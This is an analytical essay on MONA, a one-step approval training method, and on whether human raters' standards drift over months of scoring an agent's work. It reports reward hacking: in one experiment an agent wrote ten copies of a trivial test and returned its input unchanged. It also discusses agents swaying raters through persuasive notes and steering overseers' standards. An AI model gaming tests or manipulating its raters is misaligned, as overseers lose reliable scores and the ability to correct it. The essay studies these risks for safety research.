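# Can one-step approval training shift the standards of human overseers over time?

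## One-step approval training and overseers who remember

One-step approval training trains an AI agent by scoring each action immediately, based only on an overseer's judgement of that action. Later events don't change the score. This is meant to make the agent safer, because if later scores never count towards an earlier action, training gives the agent no reason to use that action to make later scores easier to get. This argument assumes that the overseer doesn't change. That is an idealisation when the overseer is a person, because people learn from what they judge, and what they learn affects their later judgements.

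Suppose a software company trains a coding agent for three months by having it work through bug reports. For each action, such as editing a file, writing a test or proposing a redesign, the agent attaches a short note explaining why, and one of ten people reads both and scores how useful the action looks. The same ten people do this throughout. If each scores eighty actions a working day, each will have judged about five thousand by the end. By then, the kind of patch that looked clever in the first week may look routine, and a habit of the agent's that once irritated everyone may seem normal.

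The score is a *reward*, the number that reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) trains the agent to increase. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a given situation, or *state*; in a language model, the network's weights determine the policy. A *step* is one action followed by a reward or a response from the environment. An *episode* is one complete run at a task, made of one or more steps. Here, an episode is one bug report from opening to closing. Each of the ten people is a *rater*. An *overseer* is whatever supplies the judgement, which can be one person, a group of raters, or a model fitted to people's ratings.

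### The ordinary objective and MONA's

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that does best over a whole episode. In state $s_i$, at step $i$ of an episode with $T$ steps, the target is

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_\pi\Big(r(s_i,\pi(s_i))+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the ways the episode might go, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. Because of the sum, an early action that earns little by itself gets credit for every later reward it makes possible. That is how an agent learns to tidy a module before extending it. It is also how an agent could learn to weaken a test suite that its own code will later have to pass.

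Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose dropping the sum. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and its target is

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_\pi\big(r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, for instance whether the code runs, and $r^A$ is the *approval*, a reward based on how useful the overseer expects the action to be, given without observing its consequences. The optimization is *myopic* in that training credits an action only with the reward of its own step. All the deliberate foresight therefore has to come from the overseer. A rater who expects a redesign to help next week can include that in today's score, which is the only way the later benefit counts in training. The overseer must not observe consequences because approval that depends on outcomes can reintroduce the deleted sum.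 The method requires only a small change to the training code. Developers collect full runs as usual, cut them into one-step episodes, add the approval to each reward and apply a standard update.

*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Developers usually respond by changing the reward once they notice the bad behaviour, which fails when nobody notices. MONA is meant to address this weakness. The paper focuses mainly on multi-step hacking, in which the high return requires at least two steps. Early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, or lead to situations that no human knows how to judge. MONA does not require the overseer to detect such a plan. Roughly, the overseer only has to rate the preparatory step below honest work.

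One-step approval training also keeps models from learning good strategies that nobody understands. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which baffled experts before they came to think it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems. But David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Daniel Filan in June 2025 that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way of tuning chat models on people's ratings, "is kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimize one response at a time. Questions about human raters under one-step approval therefore also apply to much existing practice.

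### The test-writing experiment

One of the paper's demonstrations uses a coding agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, that takes two steps per episode. It first reads a small programming problem and writes ten tests for it. Then it writes a program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, less a small penalty for length. A fixed copy of the same model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions leave out coverage (whether the tests exercise the whole problem). An agent can therefore do well by writing correct but trivial tests.

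Farquhar and colleagues ran both training methods ten times with the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also reinforced the agent's earlier choice of tests. After about 500 training updates, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a function that sorts a list, its only test was a list already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's built-in sort. MONA agents earned a lower measured return but did better on good tests that the experimenters had held back. The setting is somewhat artificial. The prompt told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to show any improvement.

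Filan asked Lindner why one-step training had not also settled on trivial tests, since a trivial test is perfectly correct. Lindner replied that the model would not start out with that habit and nothing would push it there. But he thought the main reason was probably that the scoring model also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, without being instructed to. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. If he is right, the good outcome depends partly on the scorer marking down answers such as ten copies of the same test. A human rater who had stopped finding such answers odd would give less protection, even with the same training objective.

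### Theorem 3.1

The formal case for MONA uses a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows run from cause to effect. It has nodes for the agent's decisions, for the quantities that training maximizes (utility nodes) and for everything else that matters. An agent has a *control incentive* on a node if, roughly, it could get a higher utility by controlling that node directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on a node $X$ exactly when some directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. A control incentive is a property of the graph and the objective, and it implies nothing about what the agent believes or wants.

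Theorem 3.1 applies the test. When a MONA agent takes action $a_i$, it has a control incentive on

$$s_i,\; r_i^I,\; r_i^A \quad\text{but not on}\quad s_{i+1},\dots,s_T,\; r_{i+1},\dots,r_T$$

while an ordinary agent has a control incentive on all the states and rewards from $i$ to $T$. In words, the MONA agent has an incentive over the current state and current rewards and none over later ones. (The indexing shifts here. In the diagram $s_i$ is the state that $a_i$ brings about, whereas in the objectives above it is the state in which the agent acts.) The proof is short. For an ordinary agent there is a path $a_i \to s_i \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$ for every later step $j$, and every $r_j$ is a utility node. For a MONA agent only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ are utility nodes, and no arrow leads back to them from anything later.

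The agent still has an incentive to control the current approval. The paper acknowledges that the agent can gain by making a human rater think, at this step, that the action will turn out well. In the company's case, the obvious way to do this is through the note attached to each action. Farquhar and colleagues allow agents to explain themselves before the overseer gives approval, and grant that this can make one-step hacking more likely.

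### Adding the rater to the diagram

MONA's diagram has no node for the person behind the approval. Let $h_i$ be the *rater state* when the action of step $i$ arrives: everything in the rater that affects ratings and can change, such as expectations, beliefs, skill, attention and mood. It affects the current approval ($h_i \to r_i^A$) and it persists ($h_i \to h_{i+1}$). And since the rater reads the action and remembers some of it, there is also

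$$a_i \to h_{i+1} \to r_{i+1}^A$$

The path test gives different results for $h_{i+1}$ under ordinary training and under MONA. Under ordinary training, the next approval is part of the sum, so it is a utility node for $a_i$, and the agent has a control incentive on the rater. If a reassuring note at step 3 makes the same rater more generous from step 4 to step 20, the extra approval counts toward the return for step 3. Under MONA, neither the next approval nor anything downstream of it is a utility node for $a_i$, so the agent has no control incentive on $h_{i+1}$. This benefit holds however impressionable the rater is.

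Dropping the sum changed which nodes count as utilities for $a_i$, but it left every causal connection in place. The agent's output still affects the rater, and the next score still depends on that effect.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) had already drawn this distinction for a related family of methods in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, as a person's political beliefs might be. They show how to train an agent that has no incentive to control the delicate part, but note that the agent may still affect it systematically as a side effect. Removing the incentive therefore makes the agent safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They hypothesize that political beliefs are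 relatively stable, and they call proving stability an open challenge.

Each of the ten raters' *standards* would have to be stable. A rater's standard is the rule they apply at a given time, as seen in how they score a fixed set of items. No theorem about incentives can establish that this rule is stable, because its stability depends on how people respond to months of looking at one agent's work.

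The diagram above also simplifies by letting an action change the rater only after the rater has given the score. If the note sways the rater before that, a path runs from $a_i$ through the rater's altered judgement to $r_i^A$, and the control incentive returns. The paper concedes this one-step persuasion, but the rater's memory can extend its effects to later scores. Training might favour a flattering note purely because it raises today's score, and the note might also slightly change how the rater scores tomorrow.

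Memory also crosses a boundary at which ordinary training already stops. The sum in the ordinary objective ends at $T$. When the agent closes one bug report and opens the next, no reward from the new episode flows back to the old one, but the rater who scored the old one is still sitting there. Imagine that the agent's habit of writing long functions lowers what the raters expect, and that six weeks later this is worth half a point on every score. Hundreds of episodes lie between the cause and the benefit, and neither objective gives any credit for it. On slow effects of this kind MONA offers no protection that ordinary episodic training lacks. The two methods differ over changes in the rater that pay off before the episode ends. (Other parts of a training process can restore the missing link, under either objective.)

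### Approvers with no memory

MONA's own experiments cannot show how much any of this matters, because no approver in them could remember a previous rating or change during training. In the test-writing task, the approver was a fixed language model. In a second task, the agent summarized loan applications and then decided on them, and a frozen model checked the summaries for mentions of nationality. The third task was a gridworld, a small board on which the agent pushes boxes into a hole and can cheat by blocking a camera. The experimenters computed approval in this task from the value function of a well-behaved policy (its expected future reward in each state) and added random noise with a mean of zero.

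Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the gridworld and tried more kinds of approver, again none of them human: exact, noisy, deliberately misspecified, and two sorts of classifier fitted to sampled behaviour. The best run with a fitted approver showed no reward hacking, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% for exact approval in the original results. Heath attributes the low rate to very short training runs.

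Performance in the gridworld held up well under random noise in the ratings, better than Lindner had expected. But he told Filan that random noise is "a pretty benign noise model" and that systematic bias is potentially more of a problem. He said it was an open question whether some bias in human approval accidentally rewards the groundwork for later hacking. A standard that shifts over three months would be a systematic error. If all ten raters see the same agent's work and their standards shift the same way, averaging their scores will not remove the error.

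The paper's appendices do not discuss raters who change between ratings. The closest discussion is in a section headed "No Guarantees", where Farquhar and colleagues note that a myopic agent can still complete the first stage of a long hack "by accident" if that stage happens to score well on its own. They consider this much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because long-term hacks that look good are hard to find without planning. That reply seems fair when the hack is an intricate sequence of actions, but it is weaker for changes in a rater, which may require only repeated exposure to the agent's ordinary output.

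Lindner's interview comes a little closer to the question. Filan imagined an agent that makes chemicals and happens upon one that leaves its human judge pleasantly woozy. The judge predicts giving a thumbs up while woozy, so gives one now, and gives more approval to each slightly stronger version. Lindner did not object to the scenario, but he said the fault lay in the approval, because the future outcome had leaked into it. The chemical would alter the judge, but in this example the judge only forecasts that change when giving a single approval. The interview does not discuss raters who change over thousands of real approvals.

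### Three separate claims

The worry about human raters under one-step approval combines claims that need different evidence.

1. **Drift.** The rater changes. At the end of the three months the ten people apply a different standard from the one they began with, and the change lasts. It may be for better or worse.
2. **Influence.** The agent's outputs cause some of that change, which would not have happened without them.
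3. **Selection.** Training favours certain outputs *because* they change the rater.

The ten raters' standards can drift without any influence from the agent. They may grow stricter because they have become better programmers, or because the company has revised its scoring guide. The agent can also influence their standards without having been selected to do so. For example, the raters may come to accept long functions because the agent writes so many of them, even though training never rewarded a long function for having that effect.

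Theorem 3.1 covers only selection through rewards that arrive later in the same episode. It gives no reason to doubt that raters' standards drift, or that the agent's work contributes to the drift. The company would have reason to care in any of these cases, because raters with lowered standards approve bad code whether or not training ever favoured lowering those standards.

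## How raters' standards change with what they have rated

People who score the same item twice often give it two different scores, and this alone doesn't show that their standard has changed. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), a study of demographic bias in language-model text, one annotator rated some items a second time without being told which ones. The second score matched the first exactly on 54.2% of these repeats and came within one point on 86.1%. Differences in both directions largely average out over thousands of ratings, but drift doesn't, because it moves scores in one direction.

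Several processes can shift a rater's later scores, some by making the rater stricter and others by making the rater more lenient. They also differ in how long they last, which matters over three months of bug reports because an effect that is gone by the next morning cannot build up.

### Learning what to look for

Raters rarely start with a complete standard, and they discover part of what they care about as they rate. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The developer marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen picks the checks that agree best with those marks. Nine industry practitioners tried it in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes, nearly all of them working on a prompt for picking out named entities from 100 tweets. They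 thought aloud, and the researchers looked for common themes in the transcripts.

The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out many of those criteria while grading. Shankar and colleagues call the result *criteria drift*, and they saw two forms of it in the same five people, who wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output and also reinterpreted existing criteria to better fit the model's behaviour. Two people, for example, began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure whether to accept entities taken from hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

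Adding a criterion makes a rater stricter about faults that used to pass, while loosening "all" to "most" makes a rater more lenient. Either could be an improvement. The original rule about proper nouns may have been unreasonable, and there is little reason to keep a standard that nobody has tried on real outputs. But the outputs that shaped these two people's expectations all came from the model they were judging. In the terms used for the ten raters, this is influence, though nobody had trained the model to exert it. The study had no independent measure of which grades were right, so it cannot distinguish a rater whose judgment has improved from one who has come to accept what the model can do.

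It also didn't measure how far the grades moved, since nobody graded a fixed set of outputs at the start and again at the end. Such a comparison could miss part of the change, because raters can keep giving the same scores for a while after their opinions have changed. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad.

Raters can also learn shortcuts. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small group of evaluators judged language-model answers over three rounds. They tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. The paper lists "evaluation drift" across rounds among its findings, but the third round also used a simpler task and a more analytical approach, which could account for some of the change. A code reviewer might similarly learn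 that patches with long explanatory notes usually turn out fine, and begin to score patches by their notes.

Changes in standards that come from learning are the most likely to last. A rater who discovers in the second week that a certain kind of test hides bugs will probably still check for it in the twelfth. This is an inference from ordinary experience, since Shankar and colleagues followed each person for only about an hour.

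### The item just before

The order in which items arrive also affects ratings. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested three datasets of ratings and labels from online workers for autocorrelation, meaning that the score a worker gave one item helped to predict the score of the next. They found both positive and negative autocorrelation. Sometimes a low score pulled the next one down, which psychologists call *assimilation* or *anchoring*, and sometimes a poor item made the next one look better, which they call *contrast*.

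Trained professionals with checklists show a similar effect. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting an establishment with worse compliance. The effect was stronger when the previous establishment had deteriorated than when it had improved. Inspectors also cited fewer violations the more time they had already spent inspecting that day. Similarly, a code reviewer who has just found a serious bug may well be too suspicious of the next patch.

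A toy model shows why effects of this kind don't pile up. Let $q_t$ be the score that item $t$ would get on its own, and let a fraction $c$ of the previous score carry over:

$$y_t = q_t + c\,y_{t-1}$$

With $c = 0.2$, an accidental extra point on one item adds 0.2 to the next score, 0.04 to the one after and 0.008 to the third, so the effect is negligible long before the end of the day. Contrast (a negative $c$) fades just as fast, but it also hides part of any lasting change in the agent's work. If $c = -0.2$ and every patch becomes one point worse, scores settle only $1/(1+0.2) \approx 0.83$ points lower, because each poor patch makes the next one look slightly better. About a sixth of the decline stays hidden for as long as the decline lasts, but the hidden share doesn't grow, and it disappears once the agent recovers.

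Researchers usually deal with order effects by shuffling. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares human and machine scores on different rating scales, describes giving annotators items in random order to reduce anchoring. It also describes separating sessions on the same material by about a week or more, so that people would remember less of it. Shuffling works when the items already exist. The company can shuffle a day's patches, but it can't mix the agent's twelfth-week patches into the first week's, because the version of the agent that will write them doesn't exist yet, so every rater sees the versions in the same order.

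### Slow deterioration

That fixed order matters most if the agent's work changes slowly in one direction. Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested such a case in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, using a set-up that resembles one-step approval more closely than the other experiments on changing standards do. One person accepted or rejected each of a long series of submissions before seeing the next. Bazerman disowned the paper after a failed replication, so its figures are best read as unconfirmed claims.

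In the first study, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of jars of pennies. For 16 rounds, each photograph came with an estimate of the money in the jar. To accept the estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. The jars always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14 in round 11. For the other half, the estimates rose by roughly 40 cents a round to reach $14 in the same round. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates through round 16, and nobody learned during the session whether a decision had been right.

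The three later studies changed the pay or the task. The reported approval rates for the inflated estimates cover rounds 11 to 16, except in Study 2, where participants stopped approving after round 12.

| Study | People | Approvers' pay | Approved after slow rise | Approved after sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4% of each approved estimate, with a possible penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | As in Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
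| 3, with incentives | 73 | As in Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

The pay in Study 1 gave participants a reason to approve estimates. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents. In one round out of ten, a computer checked the estimate, and the approver lost $5 if it was more than 10% out. A participant who was sure the estimate was inflated would therefore roughly break even, on average, by approving it. Studies 3 and 4 were meant to show that greed wasn't the whole explanation, and the gap between the groups remained both when approvers earned a flat fee and when they were paid only for accuracy. Approval was lowest in both groups when pay depended only on accuracy. Comparisons across the studies are rough because the participants came from different pools, but the incentives for raters of AI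 systems are presumably closer to pay for accuracy than to the scheme in Study 1.

The round-by-round figures from Study 1 help to separate this effect from the sequence effects above. In round 11, the slow group had just seen an estimate of $13.59 and the other group one of $9.99, so comparison with the previous item could explain why 26% approved in one group and 3% in the other. From round 12 onwards, both groups had just seen the same number, but their approval rates still differed, at 61% against 24% in round 12 and 61% against 37% in round 16. The influence of earlier items would therefore have to last longer than one round.

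However, the design does not show that *gradualness* was the cause. By round 11 the slow group had seen seven estimates that were more than 10% too high, and the other group had seen none. No third group saw the same inflated estimates in scrambled order. And in the group with the sudden jump, approval rose from 3% to 37% within six rounds, although the estimates had stopped changing. Gino and Bazerman suggest that these people may have adapted, or may have begun to doubt their own perception. If mere repetition causes most of the effect, a steady supply of mediocre patches would lower raters' standards about as much as a gradual decline in quality would.

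Study 2 tested whether approvers had come to believe the numbers. After 12 rounds, they stopped approving and estimated the next four jars themselves, and were paid only for estimates within 10% of the true value. The slow group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the other group's $10.23. The slow group's perception had apparently shifted by about 90 cents, but its average was still well below $14. These figures suggest that what people would approve shifted much more than what they perceived. The equivalent in code review is a rater who still notices that a function is too long but no longer marks it down.

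Gino and Bazerman argued that the process was partly unconscious. In Study 3, the slow group made decisions faster, taking 5.63 seconds on average compared with 7.38 in the other group. In a word-completion task with 12 fragments, such as F R _ _ _, which could become "fraud" or "fruit", the slow group produced an average of 0.96 words related to unethical behaviour, compared with 1.34 in the other group. The faster decisions could also be explained by people settling into a routine.

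These findings are now weak evidence. Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors describe the origin of the data in their joint papers, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Bazerman reports there that he never had the raw data and doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the results. In a message last updated in February 2025, he adds that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original results. He writes that he has "lost faith in the paper's claims".

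*Data Falsificada (Part 4)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) completed a series on the blog Data Colada that presented evidence of fraud in four papers Gino had co-authored. She has denied committing fraud. The 2009 paper is not one of the four, so the series is not direct evidence against that paper, but the series is a further reason to discount results whose raw data even the co-author never saw.

One failed replication removes the most direct experimental support for saying that people get used to slow decline when they judge someone else's work, though it doesn't show that they never do. The related evidence concerns people's own conduct. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) links a series of gradually growing offences to moral disengagement, roughly the habit of explaining one's misdeeds away. Big Think quotes researchers who found that about 60% of people cheated for the largest reward after working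 up to it, compared with about 30% of those who had no chance to cheat earlier. Those people were excusing themselves and kept the money, whereas a rater has less to excuse. It is still a plausible guess that the ten raters would come to accept ever longer functions.

### When faults become rare

Training normally makes an agent better, and that improvement can also shift raters' standards. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, when threatening faces became rarer, people began to judge neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rarer, they began to judge innocuous ones as unethical.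 Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to resist it removed it.

As an agent improves, its raters can become stricter because their category of "problematic" patches widens. Suppose that the raters' job includes flagging such patches, and that 40 of every 100 patches contain a real bug in the first week but only 4 do in the tenth. If the category widens as clear cases become rarer, the raters will start to flag patches for clumsy variable names. A patch that passed in the first week would then fail in the tenth, although neither the patch nor the scoring guide has changed.

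Some of this strictness is welcome, since a better agent can reasonably be held to a higher standard. But the effect depends on how often something occurs, regardless of its importance. If every flag carries the same penalty, the agent is penalized as much for a clumsy name in the tenth week as it was for a bug in the first. The penalties then give the agent no guidance about which of the two to avoid. An observer who looked only at the number of flags might also conclude that training had stalled.

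Levari and colleagues tested single sessions, so whether a widened category lasts from one session to the next is an open question. The cause would still be present in later sessions, however, because an agent that makes few mistakes continues to make few. This distinguishes the effect from the carry-over between neighbouring items, where each new item removes most of the previous item's influence.

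### Scoring against the agent's usual level

A rater may also judge each action against what this agent normally does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible while staying off the green squares. After every move, they set a slider labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats, coded from −50 to 50.

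The dog's behavior was scripted, so it did not learn from the feedback. The experimenters told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. The dog then behaved as described for two complete walks. A bad dog went straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. On the third walk every dog took the alright dog's detour, and the experimenters compared the workers' feedback on the first move.

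Workers gave that same move an average of 9.8 if they had been watching a bad dog, −18.3 if they had been watching an alright dog, and −10.8 if they had been watching a good dog. The dog's history therefore changed whether the average feedback was positive or negative. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 in every group, and the description of the experiment doesn't give the number of participants. Scores from the bad-dog group differed reliably from those of each other group, but the other two groups did not differ reliably from each other. The workers' expectations also came partly from the instructions, so the result doesn't show how fast a rater forms such expectations from watching alone.

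MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the *advantage function* of reinforcement learning:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward from following $\pi$ from state $s$ onward. The difference between them, the advantage, measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. As the agent learns a good action, that action becomes its usual behaviour, so the advantage falls to zero and the praise stops.

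Advantage doesn't fit the data perfectly. An alright dog that makes its usual move has an advantage of zero, but workers gave it −18.3. They may have expected progress by the third walk, or just disliked the detour from the start.

Whether this shift does harm depends on how training uses the scores. Suppose a bug has three possible fixes, with true values of 1, 2 and 3. A rater who scores by advantage gives the second fix $2-1=+1$ when the agent usually writes the first, but $2-3=-1$ once the agent usually writes the third. Approval for the same fix changes sign, but at any one time the rater still ranks the three fixes correctly. That is enough for MONA, because subtracting the same amount from the score of every action in a given state doesn't change which action scores highest.

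MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, relies on this fact. It converges to a locally best policy if the feedback equals $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ minus any quantity that doesn't depend on the action.

The ranking becomes unreliable when it combines scores from different times. The second fix earned $+1$ early on, while the better third fix, now routine, earns $3-3=0$. A model fitted to both scores as if they came from one fixed standard would learn to rank the second fix higher. MacGlashan and colleagues met a related problem on a physical robot. TAMER, an earlier method, treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward function, so it could unlearn good behaviour as a trainer's praise dwindled.

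Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, are also suspicious of pooled scores. They propose that people reward an agent for exploring early in training and later expect it to go straight for the goal. Their data came from 50 people who had given continuous feedback while agents learned three video games. Each person spent 5 minutes on bowling, 10 on a treasure hunt and 10 on hide-and-seek.

To test the idea, Ji and Chen ran short clips of the agents' behaviour through an image-recognition network and plotted the results in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to place similar items close together. Neighbouring clips had often received very different feedback, though this was less clear in the bowling game. For one participant, they also picked eight clips per game and matched each with a similar clip from a distant point in the session. The two clips in each pair had received very different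 scores.

This is weak evidence for a shifting standard. Ji and Chen based their conclusion on looking at the plots and ran no statistical test. Similar clips received different scores, but inattention or slow reactions would produce the same pattern. So would differences in context, because a three-frame clip may not show whether the agent has already seen the treasure. If the standard were shifting, clips of aimless exploring should score higher early in the session than late, but the plots' colours show only the scores, not when they were given.

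Ji and Chen's method provides a second, indirect piece of evidence. It trains on which clip scored higher, and only compares clips from the same 5 seconds, on the assumption that a person's standard stays the same for that long. Removing that restriction made the resulting agents worse. This fits a drifting standard, but it also fits any other slow change in the feedback, such as declining attention. The restriction may also help because clips from the same 5 seconds tend to come from similar situations, which makes them easier to compare fairly. The method did better than ordinary regression on the raw scores in all three games with feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, but with feedback from all 50 it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt.

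### Which effects could last for months

None of the experiments followed the same people for months, and Ibanez and Toffel measured carry-over from one inspection to the next. Estimates of how long each effect lasts therefore rest largely on whether its cause persists. The effect of the previous item should be brief because another item soon replaces it, and the effect of a long day should end with a night's sleep. The effects of learning and of an agent's usual level of work may last longer, because raters remember what they have learned and see that level of work every day.

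| Process | Effect on approval | Duration | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fades within a session or a day** | | | |
| Pull or contrast from the previous item | Either direction | A few items | Good: found in three datasets of crowdsourced ratings and labels |
| Extra suspicion after a bad case | Stricter | Measured only at the next inspection | Good: thousands of real inspections |
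| A long working day | More lenient | Probably until the rater has rested | Good: the same inspections |
| **Could accumulate over months** | | | |
| Learning what to look for | Either direction, and possibly an improvement | As long as the rater remembers | Direct but small: nine people for about an hour each, with no measure of how far grades moved |
| Faults becoming rare | Stricter as the agent improves | Probably as long as faults stay rare | Good within one session, untested beyond it |
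| Scoring against the agent's usual level | Stricter as the agent improves, more lenient as it declines | Probably as long as the rater follows the same agent | Moderate: one controlled experiment lasting three short walks, plus weak support from Ji and Chen's plots |
| Getting used to slow decline | More lenient | Unknown | Very weak: a direct replication failed and Bazerman has disowned the paper |

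## How standards drift when nothing rewards the drift

Two of the processes that could last for months are scoring against the agent's usual level and getting used to slow decline. In both, raters' expectations follow whatever the agent produces. This can move a standard a long way even if no training method, however far-sighted, could gain any reward by moving it. A small model can illustrate this, though its numbers are invented for convenience and not measured from real raters.

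### A rater who likes slightly more than the usual

Suppose the notes that the coding agent attaches to its actions differ in how confident they sound, and that the tone has nothing to do with whether the code works. Let $x$ be how confident a note sounds and $m$ the level the rater has come to expect, on the same arbitrary scale, with $m$ starting at zero. The rater likes a note best when it sounds somewhat more confident than expected, by an amount $b$. The approval is

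$$r=-(x-m-b)^2$$

It reaches its maximum of zero at $x=m+b$ and falls on either side, so successful training leads the agent to write its notes at that point.

The rater's expectation then changes. After each rating it moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the note just read, and a fraction $\rho$ of the way back to where it started:

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+\alpha(x_t-m_t)-\rho\,m_t$$

The backward pull could stand for everything else the rater reads, such as notes written by colleagues. Putting $x_t=m_t+b$ into this gives

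$$m_{t+1}=m_t+\alpha b-\rho\,m_t$$

Each rating adds the same amount, $\alpha b$, while the backward pull grows with the displacement. The two balance at $m=\alpha b/\rho$.

With $\alpha=0.02$, $b=0.5$ and $\rho=0.005$, the first rating moves the rater by only 0.01, but $m$ eventually settles 2.0 units above its start. It gets halfway there after about 138 ratings, or less than two working days at eighty ratings a day.

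By then the rater scores the same items differently. A note at 0.5, which got a perfect zero on the first day, now gets $-4$, while a note at 2.5, which would have got $-4$ on the first day, now gets zero. The agent's own notes got zero throughout, so anyone who watched only the average approval would see it stay at its maximum.

If nothing pulls the rater back ($\rho=0$), $m$ moves 10 units in 1,000 ratings and keeps moving. It doesn't move if the rater likes exactly what they expect ($b=0$).

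A learner gains nothing by shifting the rater, whatever its horizon, because the best attainable approval is zero at every value of $m$. Total approval over any number of ratings therefore can't exceed zero, and the agent reaches zero by writing each note at the level the rater likes best that day. A learner trained on single steps and one trained on the sum of a thousand steps behave identically, and each shifts the rater by 2.0. The path through the rater in the causal diagram only shows where a gain could arise, and here the gain is zero.

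The invented numbers affect the speed of the drift more than its endpoint, which depends on $\alpha$ and $\rho$ only through their ratio. If both were ten times smaller, the rater would still end up at 2.0, but would take about 1,400 ratings, or 17 working days, to get halfway. If both were a hundred times smaller, the rater would move only 0.44 units over the five thousand ratings that fit into the company's three months.

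### Adding a gain from moving the rater

Now suppose that raters who have come to expect confident notes also score everything a little higher, perhaps because they take the tone as a sign of competence. Add a term for this:

$$r=-(x-m-b)^2+c\,m$$

With $c=0.1$, each unit of displacement is worth 0.1 on every later rating. Consider a learner that maximizes average approval over an unlimited run, without discounting later rewards. If it writes every note a distance $d$ above the level the rater likes best, $m$ settles at $\alpha(b+d)/\rho$ and the average approval is

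$$-d^2+\frac{c\,\alpha\,(b+d)}{\rho}$$

This is largest at $d=c\alpha/(2\rho)=0.2$, so the far-sighted learner makes each note 0.2 more confident than the rater would like. It loses 0.04 per rating by doing this, but it shifts the rater by 2.8 units instead of 2.0, and it gains 0.08 per rating from the extra 0.8 units.

The new term doesn't change what the myopic learner writes. When the rater reads a note, $m$ is already fixed, so $c\,m$ adds the same amount to the score of every possible note. The agent still writes at $m+b$ and still displaces the rater by 2.0, so myopia removes only the 0.8 that came from steering.

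Ordinary training on episodes falls between these two cases, and is very close to the myopic one when the rater changes slowly. In an episode of 20 ratings, the first note can influence only 19 later ratings, so the best $d$ for it is about 0.018, falling to zero by the last note. The rater's average displacement settles at about 2.04, which one-step training would lower by only 0.04. If the rater changes and recovers ten times as fast, the average displacement under ordinary training rises to about 2.29, because more of the rater's change happens before the episode ends.

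### The assumptions that matter

The result depends on the agent continuing to adjust to the rater. If training stops after the first day and the agent keeps writing notes at 0.5, the rater gets used to those notes and settles at 0.4, a fifth of the earlier displacement. Most of the drift comes from the loop in which the rater gets used to the agent's notes and training then moves the agent to the level the rater now likes best.

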